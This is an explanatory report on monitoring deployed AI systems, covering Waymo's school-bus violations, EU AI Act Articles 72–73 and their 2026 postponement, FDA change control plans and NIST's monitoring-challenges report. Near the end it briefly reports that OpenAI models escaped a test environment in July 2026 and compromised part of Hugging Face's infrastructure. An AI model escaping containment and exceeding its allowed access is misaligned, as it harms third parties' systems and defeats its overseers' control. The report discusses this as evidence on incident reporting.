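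Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that the company had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant recognising when its behaviour should be better. Both can be true because a low injury rate is evidence that the cars usually avoid hitting people, even when they break this rule, but it doesn't measure how often they break it.

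A later incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, had a different cause. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test of the driving software alone would have found that it stopped correctly and sent a sensible query, but would have missed the error by the assistant, who is also part of the system.

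Five human drivers passed the same bus. If that is at all typical, a driverless car can be better than human drivers near school buses and still break the law regularly. The law requires every driver to stop every time, so the average human driver is the wrong benchmark here, even if it is suitable for crashes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that opening an inquiry is not a finding.

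The fix didn't end the behaviour, since incidents continued after it. The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show whether it helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and the period since is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per mile would have fallen even more.

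Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but police don't cite every violation, and schools close for much of the summer. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix. Waymo's cars record what is around them, so the company could probably calculate this rate.

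### Other effects outside the crash count

Some harms arise because a car stops. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed and held up other traffic. Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. In response to general concerns about cars stopping unexpectedly, Waymo says on its safety page that it counts any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. That count would not include harm to a patient who reached hospital late because a stopped car blocked an ambulance. To track such effects, Waymo or a city would have to record how often and for how long Waymo's cars obstruct traffic or emergency crews.

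A rate per mile also leaves out how many miles people travel by car. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes rose. But if it replaces a walk or a trip on a bus that runs anyway, it replaces no human-driven miles, and even a very safe car adds some risk. The effect on a city's total crashes therefore depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which the crash record doesn't include.

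## Legal duties to plan monitoring before release

Much of what outsiders know about Waymo's crashes comes from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires operators to file. The EU's AI Act goes further for AI in hiring, welfare, medicine and some other fields by requiring companies to plan their monitoring before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a narrower arrangement for medical devices, under which a manufacturer can describe future software changes in advance and then make them without a new application each time.

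### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts the duty to monitor an AI system on its *provider*, the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. One organisation can be both, as Amsterdam was with Smart Check.

The duty covers only *high-risk* systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The duty would probably not cover the accounts office's invoice model or most uses of ChatGPT and Claude Code. It does not cover driverless taxis either, because vehicles have their own safety legislation.

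Article 72 of the EU AI Act (*Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The monitoring effort should be proportionate to the risk.

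Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That would cover a pipeline like the one for detecting cars and pedestrians, in which one model's output feeds another. But the accounts office's model conflicted with a payment schedule, which is not an AI system, so a provider could comply with this part of the article and still miss the problem.

Providers must base the monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation, which they must complete before release. The same documentation must describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A separate article on risk management requires providers to use the monitoring data to look for further risks. These rules don't require providers to estimate how often each harm will occur.

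### What counts as a serious incident

Providers also have to report *serious incidents*. The Act defines these as malfunctions or other incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

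According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For AI in medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries.

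The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form on 26 September, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025).

Incident reports work best when someone can trace a particular harm to the system. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and the software slightly delays care for some of them. Among 1,000 seriously ill patients, 110 die instead of 100. Nobody can tell which ten deaths the software caused, so the hospital may report none of them. A comparison group could reveal the increase, though it would need many more than 1,000 patients to show that a rise in the death rate from 10% to 11% was unlikely to be chance.

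### The position in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | Original deadline for the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan |
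| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect and removes the Commission's power to adopt that template |
| 2 August 2026 | Articles 72 and 73 start to apply, at least on paper |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Main requirements start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main requirements start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
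| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The binding template would have listed the elements that every plan had to include. The amendment's stated reason for dropping it is to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation, which is fair because a hospital device and a recruitment tool need different measures. But providers can now also omit different elements, which will make their plans harder to compare.

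It is unclear whether anyone has to follow Article 72 today. The postponement applies to three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a timeline of the law, therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products. The rules for such products were originally due to start in August 2027, so on this reading, an amendment meant to give companies more time brought one of their duties forward.

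However, the postponed sections contain the definition of a high-risk system, the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check and the duty to write technical documentation. The amended Act also exempts systems that are on the market before those sections apply, unless their design later changes significantly. It is therefore unclear which systems, if any, a provider would have to monitor now. A cautious provider might write a plan anyway, since the voluntary template is due only three months before the first of the main requirements takes effect.

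### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA application when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This rule suits a device that changes every few years better than a model that developers want to retrain every few months.

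A *predetermined change control plan* lets a manufacturer get certain changes to a device authorised in advance. According to MedPath, the idea goes back to a 2019 white paper and gained a firmer legal basis in a 2022 law. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device application. Manufacturers don't have to submit one.

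Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in head scans and moves suspected cases to the top of a radiologist's list. The software works with one maker's scanners, and the company expects to add a second maker's. Its plan might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model to accept scans from the second maker, with the same purpose and the same users |
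| Protocol: test data | 400 scans with bleeding and 600 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Protocol: pass mark | The 95% interval for sensitivity lies above 88%, the interval for false alarms lies below 12%, and results on the old scanners stay within a set margin |
| Protocol: release | If any test fails, the old version stays in use. If all pass, hospitals receive the new version with revised instructions |
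| Impact assessment | More patients with bleeding get an early reading, but false alarms push other patients down the list |

A year later, the retrained model finds 372 of the 400 cases of bleeding, or 93% (interval about 90% to 95%). It wrongly flags 48 of the 600 other scans, or 8% (interval about 6% to 10%). The results on the old scanners have not changed. The company can release the new version without another application to the FDA. If it wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover that.

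The company set its pass mark before it had any results, so it couldn't lower the mark to suit them. Amsterdam set criteria for its pilot but apparently no numerical pass marks. The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all the changes in a plan. The combined effect of several changes caused problems for OpenAI in April 2025.

The tests in this example still measure only the software's output. Suppose a hospital takes 80 head scans a day on the second maker's machines, and four of them show bleeding. The software will flag about ten scans, six of them false alarms, and all ten patients will move ahead of the others. The patients with bleeding benefit if radiologists read flagged scans at once, but if one radiologist covers the whole hospital at night, flagged patients may gain only a few minutes while everyone else waits longer.

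The company could also forecast this effect. It might predict that the typical wait for patients with bleeding should fall from 40 minutes to 25, and that nobody else's should rise by more than 3 minutes. A hospital could check both figures against its own records. But the company could probably get its plan authorised without this forecast, using its test results and a reasoned account of the risks.

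In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, though the request created no new duty. It asked which measures and data sources work in practice, how to detect drift, what should trigger a closer look, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance. Good answers would matter for devices such as sepsis alerts, which can change the outcomes they predict.

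### Effects on people or performance of the product

Both sets of rules exist to protect people, but neither requires a numerical forecast of what will happen to them.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Provider of a high-risk system | Device manufacturer that wants changes authorised in advance |
| Compulsory | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
| What it covers | The system for as long as it exists | Specified changes to a device |
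| Numbers about the product | The provider must declare the system's accuracy | The test protocol sets the results a change must achieve |
| Effects on people | Foreseeable risks, with no expected size | Benefits and risks of the changes, with no forecast of measured outcomes |

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of anticipated effects. Besides the provider's risk assessment, it requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. They must name the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups could suffer. Amsterdam would have had to do this for Smart Check. It could have written that the model might wrongly flag more women than men, but it would not have had to set a limit on the difference. The assessment is also mainly about harms, so the city could have left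 out how many investigations it expected to avoid. This duty is also among the postponed rules.

The FDA's plan is better at producing a claim that test results can contradict, because each change either passes or fails. But that claim is usually about the software, and it covers only planned changes. Drift can make a device worse even when nobody has changed it. The AI Act's monitoring duty covers drift, and the provider's declared accuracy can serve as the baseline.

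The AI Act has a shortcut like the FDA's. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as *substantial modifications*, which would require a new assessment. Under both sets of rules, a company can avoid later work by describing a change early, but it gets no similar benefit for forecasting an effect on patients or job applicants.

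### What practitioners lack

A legal duty to monitor is of limited use if nobody knows how to monitor well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-4, collects problems from three workshops and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the accounts office.

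| Category | Example from the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the model still find most of the mistakes? |
| Operational | Do its flags arrive before the midnight payment run? |
| Human factors | Do clerks read the flags, and do they trust them too much? |
| Security | Can a dishonest supplier word an invoice to get it past the model? |
| Compliance | Does the office handle suppliers' data lawfully? |
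| Large-scale impacts | Do small suppliers wait longer for their money than large ones? |

The sixth category is narrower than its name suggests. To keep the work manageable, NIST limited the report to an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out broad indicators of society, economic trends and the spread of AI. A national rise in unemployment among accounts clerks would therefore be out of scope, even if software like this had helped cause it.

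Many of the gaps concern baselines. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds at which a change would trigger a review. The correct answers needed to check a model's output are often late, expensive or missing. Records may be scattered across several computer systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened in a single case.

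Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the research papers, and covered a wider range of problems than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which would fit the shortage of tests of human interaction that the DeepMind group found in 2023.

The report is a good source on what experts find difficult, but it doesn't reliably show how common each difficulty is. The organisers invited people to the two smaller workshops, took notes instead of recording, and counted comments and papers. They did not survey how many organisations monitor their systems or what those organisations find.

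### Developer or deployer

The workshop participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The AI Act gives the main responsibility to the provider, which can usually change the model, but the deployer is more likely to know what happened to the people affected.

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and 200 employers run it on their own computers, each with 100 applicants over 50. The company expects the software to reject 20% of those applicants, but it actually rejects 22%. One employer would see about 22 rejections instead of 20, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. If five employers shared their figures, the company would see about 110 rejections instead of 100, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in four. With figures from all 200, it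 would see about 4,400 instead of 4,000, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

So the provider needs data from many deployers, and they may not supply it. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Another article requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. This gives the provider some influence, because its instructions could specify a measure, a denominator and a date for sending the figures. But Rao and colleagues cite work showing that activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not share without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. In this example, totals for each employer would be enough and would reveal much less than the logs.

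A deployer can also become the provider, with the provider's monitoring duty, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies the system. An employer that retrained the sorting software on its own past hiring decisions could become the provider in this way, and the original company's baseline would no longer describe the model in use.

### Paperwork or evidence

A monitoring plan can easily become a formality, even when the law requires one. A provider might write that it will review accuracy every quarter and take action where appropriate, which is as hard to prove wrong as the accounts office's promise to "monitor its performance". The voluntary formats for recording expected effects have the same weakness.

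Compliance work can hinder measurement. One participant in NIST's workshops described waiting months for approval of field studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Another asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. These are individual comments, but the EU's lawmakers also concluded that the AI Act was more burdensome than they had expected.

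There can be little direct evidence yet on whether providers comply with Article 72, because its main requirements are still to come. Some companies do report incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told European regulators that its models had escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The escape happened during an internal test, so it is weak evidence of how well companies monitor products in ordinary use. For the FDA's plans, it would be more useful to know how often a plan's own pass mark has stopped a release than how many devices have a plan.

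The best evidence in favour of legal duties comes from driverless cars. The crash reports that NHTSA requires let IIHS check Waymo's record independently. But NHTSA doesn't require companies to report mileage, so comparison was possible only for companies that chose to publish theirs.

Article 73 has the same gap. If one recruitment system has 10 serious incidents in a million applications and another has 5 in 100,000, the second has five times the rate. A regulator who saw only the incident reports would think the first was worse. Article 72 could fill the gap, since a monitoring plan can include the number of uses, but it doesn't specifically require it.

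Regulators can also hold a provider to a plan written before release. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is usually the main supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the amended Act, the office can order such a company to keep data and documents, and can fine it for breaching any applicable provision. With those powers, it could compare a plan with what the company later measured. It would learn much more if the plan contained an expected value, the number of cases that value was based on and a date for checking it. The Commission could still include all of these in the template due in September 2027.
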